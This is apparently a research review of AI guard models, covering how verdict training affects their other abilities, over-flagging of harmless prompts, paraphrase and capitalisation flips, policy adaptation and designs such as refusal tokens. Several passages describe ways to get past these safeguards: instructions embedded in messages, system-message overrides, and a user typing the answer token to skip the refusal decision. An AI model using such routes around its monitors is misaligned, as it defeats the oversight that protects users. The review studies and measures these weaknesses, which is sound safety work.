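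On OpenbookQA, the second stage raised accuracy from 73.6% to 81.6%, and the model's TriviaQA score still rose, from 17.6 to 21.1. This suggests that the second stage can improve the trained task without harming other abilities. The RTE result is weaker evidence because the soft prompt alone already scored 91.3%, so it must have learned the decision as well as the format. The second stage may have done little damage there because it had little left to learn. None of these tasks concerns safety, and all the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters.

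### Labels in place of summaries

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found the same fault in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model Meta used to make Llama Guard. They fine-tuned separate copies on 2,000 examples of sentiment classification, paraphrase detection or natural language inference, then asked the copies to write summaries and questions, with worked examples in the prompt. The copies scored almost zero, and most of their outputs were classification labels.

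The template was part of the cause. Every prompt had begun with the same characters, whatever its task, which may have made a request for a summary look like a classification task. When Yang and colleagues used prompts with different openings, the model trained on sentiment began to write summaries again, but it still failed to write questions. In the terms used above, its ability to summarise was untouched outside the template, and its ability to write questions was either hidden or erased.

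Putting worked examples in the training prompts also reduced the problem, but it generally lowered accuracy on the classification tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest the model may copy labels from the examples instead of classifying the input.

Fine-tuning can bias a model toward its training targets even when it doesn't generate text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities. They compared the probabilities it gave to the correct name and three wrong ones. Its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it gave higher probabilities to names that had been targets in training, whatever the question.

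### Newer models

The closest evidence from a recent model is more reassuring. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B only on one-token labels for cyber harm. The model could still reason in text before giving a score, and the ROC-AUC of those scores rose from 0.84 to 0.94. One-token training also made models more likely to mention dangerous actions when summarising an AI agent's work. Learning from labels therefore improved free text, which is the opposite of format specialisation. But both tests concerned harmful or suspicious behaviour, so unrelated abilities such as translation may have suffered.

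The same model had trouble with new questions about familiar material. After it was trained on harm labels, the team showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this, so the ability was probably hidden rather than erased.

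Several differences could explain why Qwen3 could still write while mT5 and Llama 2 mostly gave labels. Qwen3 had already learned to follow instructions, and the team trained it at a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for mT5 and 0.002 for Llama 2. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. The Qwen3 model was also experimental, and we found no before-and-after test of general abilities for a released guard such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard.

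Fine-tuning on long answers can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass on written reasoning raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 61.8% to 69.3%. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. A learning rate five times smaller lowered the IFEval score further, to 40.5%, so reducing the rate doesn't always limit the loss. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) also found that Llama 3 8B Instruct's IFEval scores fell after fine-tuning on particular tasks, with the largest drops for reasoning and medicine. Merging the models from before and after fine-tuning largely restored the scores.

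### How far the output distribution moves

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs among those it generates itself, often causes less forgetting than supervised training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, using maths, chemistry questions and tool use as new tasks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on general benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. As the model improved at the new task, its general scores fell with supervised training but barely changed with reinforcement learning.

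The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. The training algorithm mattered less than this divergence. In the image experiment, any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the fully accurate labels closest to the original model's outputs, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

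Reinforcement learning better preserves a model's other abilities when many outputs are equally good, because it tends to settle on those the model already favours. A guard model trained to give only a verdict has one correct output per message, so this advantage would probably be small. It would probably be larger for a guard that reasons first, since different reasoning can lead to the same verdict.

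The divergence also suggests a reason to request the format in the training prompt. Suppose training raises a model's format certainty to 0.999 and changes nothing else about the first token. If the format certainty was 0.2 before, the divergence is

$$0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.999} + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.001} \approx 7.3 \text{ bits}$$

If the prompt had already raised the probability to 0.98, the divergence is only 0.06 bits. An instruction-tuned model asked for a 1 or a 0 may start close to that case, which could help explain the Qwen3 result. The mT5 experiment fits this explanation less well. Before training, mT5 scored 47.7% on RTE, about what guessing between two labels would give, so it was probably already writing "True" or "False". It still lost its trivia answers. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a label can be the most likely output and still have a low probability.

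### LoRA and forgetting

Many developers expect LoRA to preserve more of a model's abilities than full fine-tuning because it restricts how the weights can change. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small encoder, on several classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so its smaller drop was partly due to the model learning the tasks less well.

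Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning comes from comparing the methods at a single learning rate each. They tried a range of rates on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and saved versions throughout training. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, as long as they fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining. They found the same pattern with Llama 2 on maths. When they kept only the rate that was best for learning, they reproduced the older finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

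The learning rate also matters when comparing LoRA with similar methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings and the highest in another, where the selected learning rate was unusually high. None of these comparisons used safety verdicts. They give more reason to measure a guard model's general abilities at several learning rates than to prefer a particular training method, although LoRA's changes are easy to remove afterwards.

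### Free text from Llama Guard

Llama Guard can still continue any text, but Inan and colleagues say it may produce unsafe language in chat, mainly because it has no safety training for that use. Outside contractors who attacked the model found no risks beyond those of the pretrained Llama 2. This is weak evidence of safety because the pretrained Llama 2 had no safety training for chat either. The test also did not measure how well Llama Guard still writes, or how often it answers an ordinary question with "safe".

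Inan and colleagues also warn that text inside a message may alter or bypass the guard's intended use, and *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) repeats this warning. A guard can therefore sometimes be led to answer a message instead of classifying it, so a developer who sends its output straight to users or to other software can't assume that it will always be a verdict. Constrained decoding prevents stray text, but the verdict can still be wrong.

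## How verdicts hold up on unfamiliar prompts and new policies

A guard that always returns a well-formed verdict can still misjudge a message that differs from its training data. The message may come from a new source, look harmful without being so, or express a familiar idea in other words. A developer may also add a policy rule that was absent from training.

### Small trained guards and a large prompted model

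Alderete and colleagues tested their 400-million-parameter models, all trained on Aegis 2.0, on prompts from three other sources. WildJailbreak supplied 15,000 synthetic prompts, both harmful and harmless, some plain and some written like jailbreaks. ToxicChat supplied 10,165 real user prompts, of which 7.3% are toxic. OR-Bench supplied 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, plus 655 toxic ones to detect guards that never flag anything. For comparison, they also prompted Ministral 3 8B Instruct for verdicts without training it.

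The table gives balanced accuracy in the first three columns and the share of prompts flagged in the last two, all in per cent. The trained models are the fully fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless | OR-Bench, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained decoder | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.4 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| Untrained encoder | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
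| Decoder, head | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, generated verdict | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Encoder, head | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Prompted 8B, generated verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Every trained model, including the LoRA versions, beat the 8B model's generated verdict on Aegis 2.0 but trailed it by 8 to 23 points on WildJailbreak. The weakest on WildJailbreak, a LoRA decoder with a head, scored 54.5%, little better than guessing. On OR-Bench, the trained models flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3% and caught more of the toxic ones.

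On ToxicChat, models with a head scored between 4.8 points below the 8B and 2.2 points above it, while the decoders trained to write a reason beat it by 4 to 6 points. Part of that lead comes from the 8B's formatting errors, since it named neither label in 3.5% of its answers and the team counted those as wrong. When the team instead compared the probabilities of its two label words, the 8B scored 84.0%, close to the stronger trained models.

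The generated-verdict models read only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, and 81% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts are longer than that. This truncation probably isn't the main cause of their low scores, because the decoder with a head read 256 tokens, enough to fit all but 19% of those prompts in full, and did no better.

### Why a new threshold doesn't fix the errors

A guard that flags too many harmless prompts may only need a higher threshold. That works if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, which ROC-AUC measures. The next table compares the 8B model, scored by its label words, with the two fully fine-tuned models that have a head.

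| Test set | Prompted 8B | Encoder, head | Decoder, head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.896 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.863 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.664 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.597 |
| Forum prompts | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.829 |

On WildJailbreak, the 8B scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 90% of the time. The decoder does so only 60% of the time, and changing its threshold cannot fix that. Alderete and colleagues set each threshold so that a model caught as many harmful prompts as the 8B's generated verdicts did. Even the encoder, the best of the trained models, then flagged 30% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, against 2.6% for the 8B, and 20% of WildJailbreak's, against 4.9%. On ToxicChat, the encoder flagged fewer harmless prompts than the 8B (4.4% against 6.9%), but it flagged more than the 8B when the 8B's unlabelled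 answers were left out.

The trained models ranked the forum prompts as well as the 8B model did, or slightly better. The labels on these prompts mark whether each one is a jailbreak template, not whether it is harmful. About a third of the prompts also appear in the Aegis 2.0 training data, so the set is a poor test of how the models handle unfamiliar text.

The team recorded only verdicts, not scores, for the generated-verdict models, so it could not run this analysis on them or rule out that a bad threshold caused some of their errors.

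### Training or size?

The 8B model is about twenty times larger than the trained models, belongs to another model family, and may have seen the test prompts during pretraining. Any of these could explain its lead, so these results don't establish that verdict training makes a guard brittle.

Comparison with the untrained versions suggests that verdict training did not cause the small models' errors on unfamiliar prompts. Training raised the encoder's balanced accuracy from 50.6% to 82.4% on ToxicChat and from 50.6% to 69.6% on WildJailbreak, both unfamiliar sources, though it helped less there than on Aegis 2.0. The untrained encoder flagged only 1.5% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but it also caught only 1.2% of the toxic ones, so it could not tell the two apart even before training.

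Alderete and colleagues did not fine-tune the 8B model itself on Aegis 2.0 and repeat the tests, which would have measured how training affects a model that can already do the task. They suggest that the repeated unsafe prompts in Aegis 2.0 may have increased false alarms.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest, an older test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts. If a guard flags a quarter of them, that rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points from sampling alone. Alderete and colleagues chose OR-Bench because its 15,000 harmless prompts reduce this error to a fraction of a point.

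The larger uncertainty comes from training. Among models trained in the same way with different random seeds, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged had a standard deviation of 9 to 20 points, compared with at most 2 points for balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0. Two guards can therefore perform equally well on familiar data but, by chance, differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts that look harmful. This makes a published over-refusal rate for a single trained guard weak evidence about its training method.

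In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compare two models with the same main training data. GLiGuard, a 300-million-parameter encoder from the company Fastino Labs, was trained on the data behind the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. GLiGuard's average F1 on five sets of prompts is 87.7, almost the same as WildGuard's 88.0. On XSTest's chatbot responses, however, GLiGuard scores 74.3 and WildGuard 94.7.

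GLiGuard also overrides a "safe" verdict when it detects a category of harm, but it still scores only 75.0 without that rule. The larger model may distinguish look-alikes better because of its size or its pretraining. Size alone is not enough, since PolyGuard-Qwen, another guard with 7 billion parameters, scores 63.4 on the same test.

Zaratiana and colleagues inspected GLiGuard's errors by hand. The model flagged the fragment "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings as hate, apparently reacting to single words or subjects without enough context. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories, which contain many harmless words.

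Some apparent errors came from faulty test labels. GLiGuard flagged a request to find a hit man, which one benchmark labels safe. Other benchmarks label short replies such as "Yes, that is the one" as unsafe, probably because annotators saw the rest of the conversation. A measured false-alarm rate therefore counts some correct verdicts as errors.

### The same meaning in other words

A safety verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard model assigned the chatbot refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but assigned "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The meanings differ slightly, because the second refusal implies that the user's request was unsafe, but neither contains anything harmful. The word "unsafe" may itself have lowered the score, as it did when Liu and colleagues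 gave guards that word as the entire message.

To measure the problem on a larger scale, Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts about social groups, paraphrase its answers, and remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. For each original answer, they recorded whether any remaining paraphrase moved the guard's score across 0.5.

Paraphrasing flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had scored at 0.75 or more for safety. It flipped 24% to 83% of verdicts on answers with middling scores, and 36% to 75% on those scored at 0.25 or less. The guards were confident that the answers in this last group were unsafe, yet their verdicts often flipped. The group was probably small, though, since its flip rates include round figures of 50% and 75%. Some of its answers may have been harmless ones that the guard had misjudged because of an odd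 phrase, in which case a paraphrase would correct the verdict.

Their remedy trains the guard to give all versions of an answer the same score. If the versions have safety scores $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and the common target is $\hat p$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

This training needs no human labels, but the choice of target score matters. Suppose five versions score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Training towards the mean, 0.56, would teach the guard to rate all five as safe, although three of them scored as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds and check which way the middle half is skewed. Here it is skewed towards the high scores, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35. If it is skewed towards the low scores, the target is the 75th percentile, and if it is roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the median, for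 example the 40th percentile.

Training towards the mean gave fewer flips than training towards the lopsided target, but it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, apparently because it pushed scores towards "safe" in general. That shift can reduce flips by itself, since a guard that labels everything safe never flips. With the lopsided target, accuracy generally rose, and each guard's average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%. That average weights the three score ranges equally, so the share of all answers that flipped may be much lower.

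The evidence is weaker for paraphrase styles absent from training. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers as Shakespeare, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped, grouped by the guard's safety score for the original answer.

| Guard | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, before | 58.3 | 84.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after | 37.0 | 74.6 | 10.0 |
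| Granite Guardian 8B, before | 20.0 | 68.9 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 8B, after | 16.7 | 72.0 | 26.9 |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to new styles. In these figures, however, results got worse in half of the comparisons, and flips among the confidently safe answers rose for both guards. Training also moves answers from one range to another, so a row may not describe the same answers before and after training.

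Changing a prompt's typography can affect verdicts as much as rephrasing it. When Alderete and colleagues put whole prompts into capitals, the balanced accuracy of their trained models on Aegis 2.0 fell by 8 to 23 points. Capitalized text splits into different tokens, which are less common in a model's training data. The decoders trained to write reasons lost the least, about 8 points.

### Does the policy in the prompt matter?

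A guard trained on one policy may keep applying it even when the prompt contains a different one. Ordinary accuracy can hide this because safety policies overlap so much. If the old and new policies give the same verdict on 90% of test messages, a guard that ignores the new policy and applies the old one perfectly scores 90%.

A sharper test would give the guard the same message under two policies that require opposite verdicts. For example, most safety policies allow a post explaining how to cheat in a video game, but a forum that bans cheating would forbid it. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets one verdict in each pair right and scores 50%, however accurately it applies the policy it was trained on.

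Inan and colleagues intended users to adapt the first Llama Guard, released in 2023, by writing new category descriptions into the prompt (zero-shot adaptation) or by also adding a few worked examples (few-shot adaptation). To prepare the model for this, they deleted the violated category from some training prompts. Deletion only makes a policy more lenient, so it gives the model no examples of harmless messages that become violations under a new rule, which is the kind of case the gaming forum needs it to handle.

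### Training on many policies

More variety in training should make memorising a single policy less useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained guards on 19 lists of categories containing 167 policies, some of them for schools and for technology companies' personnel departments. Each training prompt contains a sample of categories from one list, always including the correct one. The guard writes its reasoning, then a verdict and a category.

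After a short round of supervised training on 1,383 examples, the team used reinforcement learning. For each message the model generates several outputs, and each earns the reward

$$R = R_f\,(\alpha_1 R_s + \alpha_2 R_c), \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

where $R_s$ is 1 for the right verdict, $R_c$ is 1 for the right category, and $R_f$ is 1 for a correct format, 0.5 for a correct but long-winded one and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, a well-formatted output with the right verdict and the wrong category earns 0.5. Training makes outputs more likely if they earn more than the average for that message.

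The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four test sets whose policies did not appear in training. RSafe, an earlier method, puts a fixed policy list in every prompt. Li and colleagues retrained it on GSPR's data.

| Model | Verdict | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.77 | 5.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 92.70 | 76.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RSafe | 91.75 | 18.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPR prompts, no category reward | 92.98 | 72.16 |
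| Qwen3-8B, GSPR | 93.11 | 79.85 |

GSPR improved on its base model by 0.4 points in verdicts and 3.4 in categories. On OpenAI's moderation data, it was less accurate than the base model, at 83.3% against 85.3%. The averages have little room for improvement, partly because one of the four sets, HEx-PHI, contains only harmful prompts, so flagging too much doesn't lower a guard's score there. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained more from the same training, 6 points in verdicts and 25 in categories.

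The comparison with RSafe is more informative about policies. With the same base model, data and reward, switching from a fixed list to varied ones raised category accuracy from 18% to 72%. Training on a fixed list seems to have badly damaged the base model's ability to pick a category from a new list. But the varied prompts also ask explicitly for a category, so part of the difference may be due to format specialisation. Llama Guard 3's low score is hard to interpret for the same reason, because Li and colleagues found that it kept to its own output format regardless of the request.

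Verdict accuracy changed by little more than a point between the two kinds of training. GSPR's sampling may explain this, because it always keeps the correct category in the prompt, so removing other categories never turns an unsafe message into a safe one. The model has to use the list to name the category, but it can often reach the verdict from a general idea of harm. Li and colleagues test each dataset with its own policy list, so content and policy change together, and a high verdict score doesn't show whether the guard relied on the content or the policy.

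### Labels as part of the input

GLiGuard takes the names of its tasks and labels as input, followed by the text to be judged. A special marker precedes each label. The encoder processes the names and text together, so its internal state at each marker depends on both the label's name and the text. A small network, shared by all labels, turns each state into a score. This design can score labels added after training, unlike a conventional classification head, which has fixed outputs. One pass takes 26 milliseconds on a short text, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

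It is easier for a model to accept a new label as input than to apply it correctly. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on a single scheme of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. During training they shuffled the labels and dropped each one 15% of the time, which teaches the model to handle shorter lists but not new definitions. They leave tests on other schemes to future work.

The design also limits a developer's ability to remove a harm category. GLiGuard classifies content as "safe" or "unsafe" separately from naming the harm, and it returns "unsafe" if either task detects a problem. A developer who deletes the copyright category would probably still get "unsafe" for many copyright violations, because the model was trained for the safe/unsafe task on data that counted them as unsafe.

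### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, relies most on the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons from a policy supplied along with the content. Its final answer can still have a fixed format. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software wrapper that supplies the policy as the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and asks for a reply ending in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

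OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with the general-purpose models they came from, with OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner and with GPT-5. In the first test, each model receives several policies at once and must label the text correctly under every one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right on all policies | F1, OpenAI moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
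|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |

A score of 46% can reflect much higher accuracy on each individual policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five 47% of the time.

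This test comes closer than GSPR's to holding the content fixed while the policy varies, since one text can violate some policies and comply with others. A guard with only a general idea of harm would tend to give the same answer under every policy. Guard training raised the score by 14 points for the larger model and 12 for the smaller, compared with 2 to 4 points on the two public datasets. This suggests that training improved the models' ability to apply written policies as well as to recognize harmful text. But the policies and data are OpenAI's own, and neither document specifies whether the test policies also appeared in training. The test also doesn't reverse a rule, unlike the gaming example.

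The model's written reasoning can include invented content, such as language that doesn't match the policy it received, so a developer can't assume that the model applied only the rules supplied. OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could override the system message and trick the model into a forbidden reply. The larger guard resisted 73% of these attempts and the smaller 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they came from. These tests used the guards for chat, which OpenAI advises against, but the text they moderate can contain similar instructions.

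OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that applies a written policy, and it recommends considering such classifiers for more complex risks. It favours the reasoning model when policies change quickly, when examples are scarce or when an explained label matters more than speed. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they select to Safety Reasoner.

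## Designs that keep free text alongside the verdict

OpenAI gets fixed verdicts without giving up free text by running fast classifiers first and a reasoning model second. Other designs put a verdict token at the start of a chat model's own reply, or build the guard from the chat model's weights. Some try to make the reply safer instead of blocking it.

### A decision token at the start of the reply

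In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of two new tokens, one for a refusal and one for an answer. The training data combined ordinary chat with about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should turn down, and about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble those requests but deserve an answer. LaMDA also used one set of parameters to chat and classify, but it scored a reply after writing it, whereas this model chooses the token first and writes the reply based on it.

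The model computes the refusal token's probability before it writes anything. Software compares this probability with a threshold $T$ and inserts the refusal token if the probability is higher. Suppose four requests have refusal probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.97. With $T = 0.5$, the model refuses the last two. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 makes it refuse the second as well, and raising $T$ to 0.8 makes it refuse only the fourth. Changing $T$ takes effect at once, whereas the usual way to adjust how often a model refuses is to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain.

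The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Some of the first group are dangerous. Others are incomplete, have no definite answer ("indeterminate") or treat the model as a person ("humanizing"), for example by asking for its opinions. In one version of the model, each of the five kinds of refusal had its own token. The table gives F1 and the percentage of requests refused.

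| Model and threshold | F1 | Humanizing | Indeterminate | Should be answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 0.918 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 18.2 |
| One refusal token, no threshold | 0.940 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 13.3 |
| One refusal token, $T = 0.1$ | 0.938 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 22.8 |
| Five refusal tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 11.6 |
| Five refusal tokens, $T = 0.1$ for these two kinds | 0.946 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 11.9 |

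With a single token, lowering the threshold caught more of the requests that deserved refusal, but it also raised wrong refusals from about 50 to 86 of the 379 answerable requests. Separate tokens let the team lower the threshold for only the two weakest categories, which added about one wrong refusal. That result is probably slightly better than it would be on new requests, because the team chose the threshold by maximising F1 on the same test requests.

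For dangerous requests, the token mainly adds control, since the model refused 99.2% of them without it and 99.5% with it. Adding the token didn't lower average scores on general benchmarks, which were 61.6% without it and 62.0% with it, probably because most of the training data was still ordinary chat.

Jain and colleagues warn that the token does not guarantee the text that follows. A judge model classified the replies after each token:

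| Token | Reply refuses | Reply answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,019 | 29 |
| Answer | 46 | 277 |

About 3% of the replies after a refusal token were answers, and 14% of those after an answer token were refusals. Many of the answers after a refusal token came from humanizing requests, where the reply included a disclaimer that the model had no opinions and then a summary of the evidence, which is arguably the right reply. Some mismatches may be mistakes by the judge, which agreed with human labels on only about 91% of a sample.

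Changing the threshold cannot remove refusals that the model has learned to write without the token. In a second experiment, on questions about events before and after the model's training cutoff, the rate of wrong refusals did not fall below about 35% at any threshold. Jain and colleagues attribute this to refusals in the ordinary chat data.

The probability is also a poor estimate of how often the model will refuse. The expected calibration error was 0.12 for the token itself and 0.27 for the replies, and temperature scaling reduced these only to 0.11 and 0.23. A developer who wants a particular refusal rate therefore has to find the threshold by testing. The service must also stop users from typing the answer token, because placing it at the start of the reply could bypass the decision.

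### A guard that shares the chat model's weights

Adding a refusal token changes the chat model, and verdict training can damage a model's other abilities. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) avoids this risk by keeping the guard's changes in a detachable LoRA adapter. With the adapter off, the system writes replies using the chat model's original weights and output layer, so the guard's training cannot cause any forgetting. To judge a text, the system switches on the adapter and replaces the output layer with a classification head, which has one output for "unsafe" and one for each of 14 harm categories.

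The design is meant for phones and other devices with little memory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the guard adds about 10 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take about 20 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a separate guard of 8 billion parameters.

Elesedy and colleagues trained the adapters on BeaverTails and compared them with Llama Guard 3 on three datasets. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

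| Guard | Added parameters | BeaverTails | OpenAI moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 10 million | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

LoRA-Guard's lead on BeaverTails is weak evidence about the design, because the model was trained on that dataset's training split. A better comparison is an older Llama Guard that had also been fine-tuned on BeaverTails, though with a different split. Its F1 was 0.85 with 10% false positives, and LoRA-Guard's was 0.88 with 15%. This comparison is still imperfect because, as Alderete and colleagues point out, the models compared with LoRA-Guard have a different base model and different training data.

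On OpenAI's moderation data, LoRA-Guard caught 56% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 79%. Elesedy and colleagues also report that LoRA-Guard flagged 51% of the harmless prompts, and suggest that BeaverTails sets a low bar for calling something unsafe. The 51% is hard to reconcile with their reported precision of 83%, which would mean a false-positive rate of about 18% if about 60% of the test prompts were harmful, as Llama Guard 3's results imply. Whichever figure is right, the small adapter did worse than the separate guard on this unfamiliar data.

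LoRA-Guard saves memory but not much computation. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results called keys and values for every token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. An adapter changes these results. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) notes that a LoRA path therefore cannot reuse the stored keys and values and has to process the whole context again. Each check of a long conversation takes about as much computation as reading it with a full-size guard.

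*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes another kind of adapter, a small side network attached to the chat model. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is attached at every fourth layer. The chat model receives the conversation without an added instruction to classify it, so in principle it needs to process the conversation only once for both the reply and the verdict.

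LoRA-Guard also needs access to the chat model's weights, so it can't be used with models available only through a provider's service. It has to be retrained for each new policy because its categories are fixed outputs of the classification head.

### A verdict first and an explanation on request

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard model that gives its verdict in the first token it generates, which stands for either "safe" or one of 28 risk categories. If the developer lets generation continue, it then generates an explanation. The model comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

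The probability of the first token serves as a confidence score, and the developer can set a separate threshold $\tau_c$ for each category $c$. The guard returns "unsafe" only if the probability of the category it chose reaches that category's threshold. If it chooses "dangerous weapons" with probability 0.62, the verdict is "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.5 and "safe" at 0.8. So a service for children and a service for security researchers can use the same model with different thresholds.

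The rule can miss an unsafe message that fits several risk categories. Suppose the guard assigns probabilities of 0.36 to "malicious code", 0.34 to "hacker attack" and 0.30 to "safe". The total probability that the message is unsafe is 0.70, but the top category is below 0.5, so the rule returns "safe". A developer who needs only a binary decision can avoid this by adding the probabilities of all the risk categories.

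The larger YuFeng-XGuard model averaged an F1 of 82.8 on ten sets of prompts, ahead of 79.4 for PolyGuard, the best competing guard. This lead comes from two of the sets. One is S-Eval, which supplied YuFeng-XGuard's categories and a key part of its training data. The other tests over-refusal, where YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 and PolyGuard 10.3. PolyGuard averaged slightly higher on the other eight sets, at 87.2 against 86.7. YuFeng-XGuard's clearest advantage is therefore that it flags fewer harmless prompts that look harmful, though its score on that test is still low.

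YuFeng-XGuard's training could make a policy stricter as well as more lenient, whereas Llama Guard's could only make it more lenient. A larger model wrote new rules for existing examples, adding a category or widening or narrowing an old one. Some of these rules changed the verdict from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. On a test with new rules for an online shop, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B reached 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.92 when it reasoned first. On a second test, which widened or narrowed existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 was 0.75, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The YuFeng-XGuard team built both tests, so the test rules may resemble those used in training.

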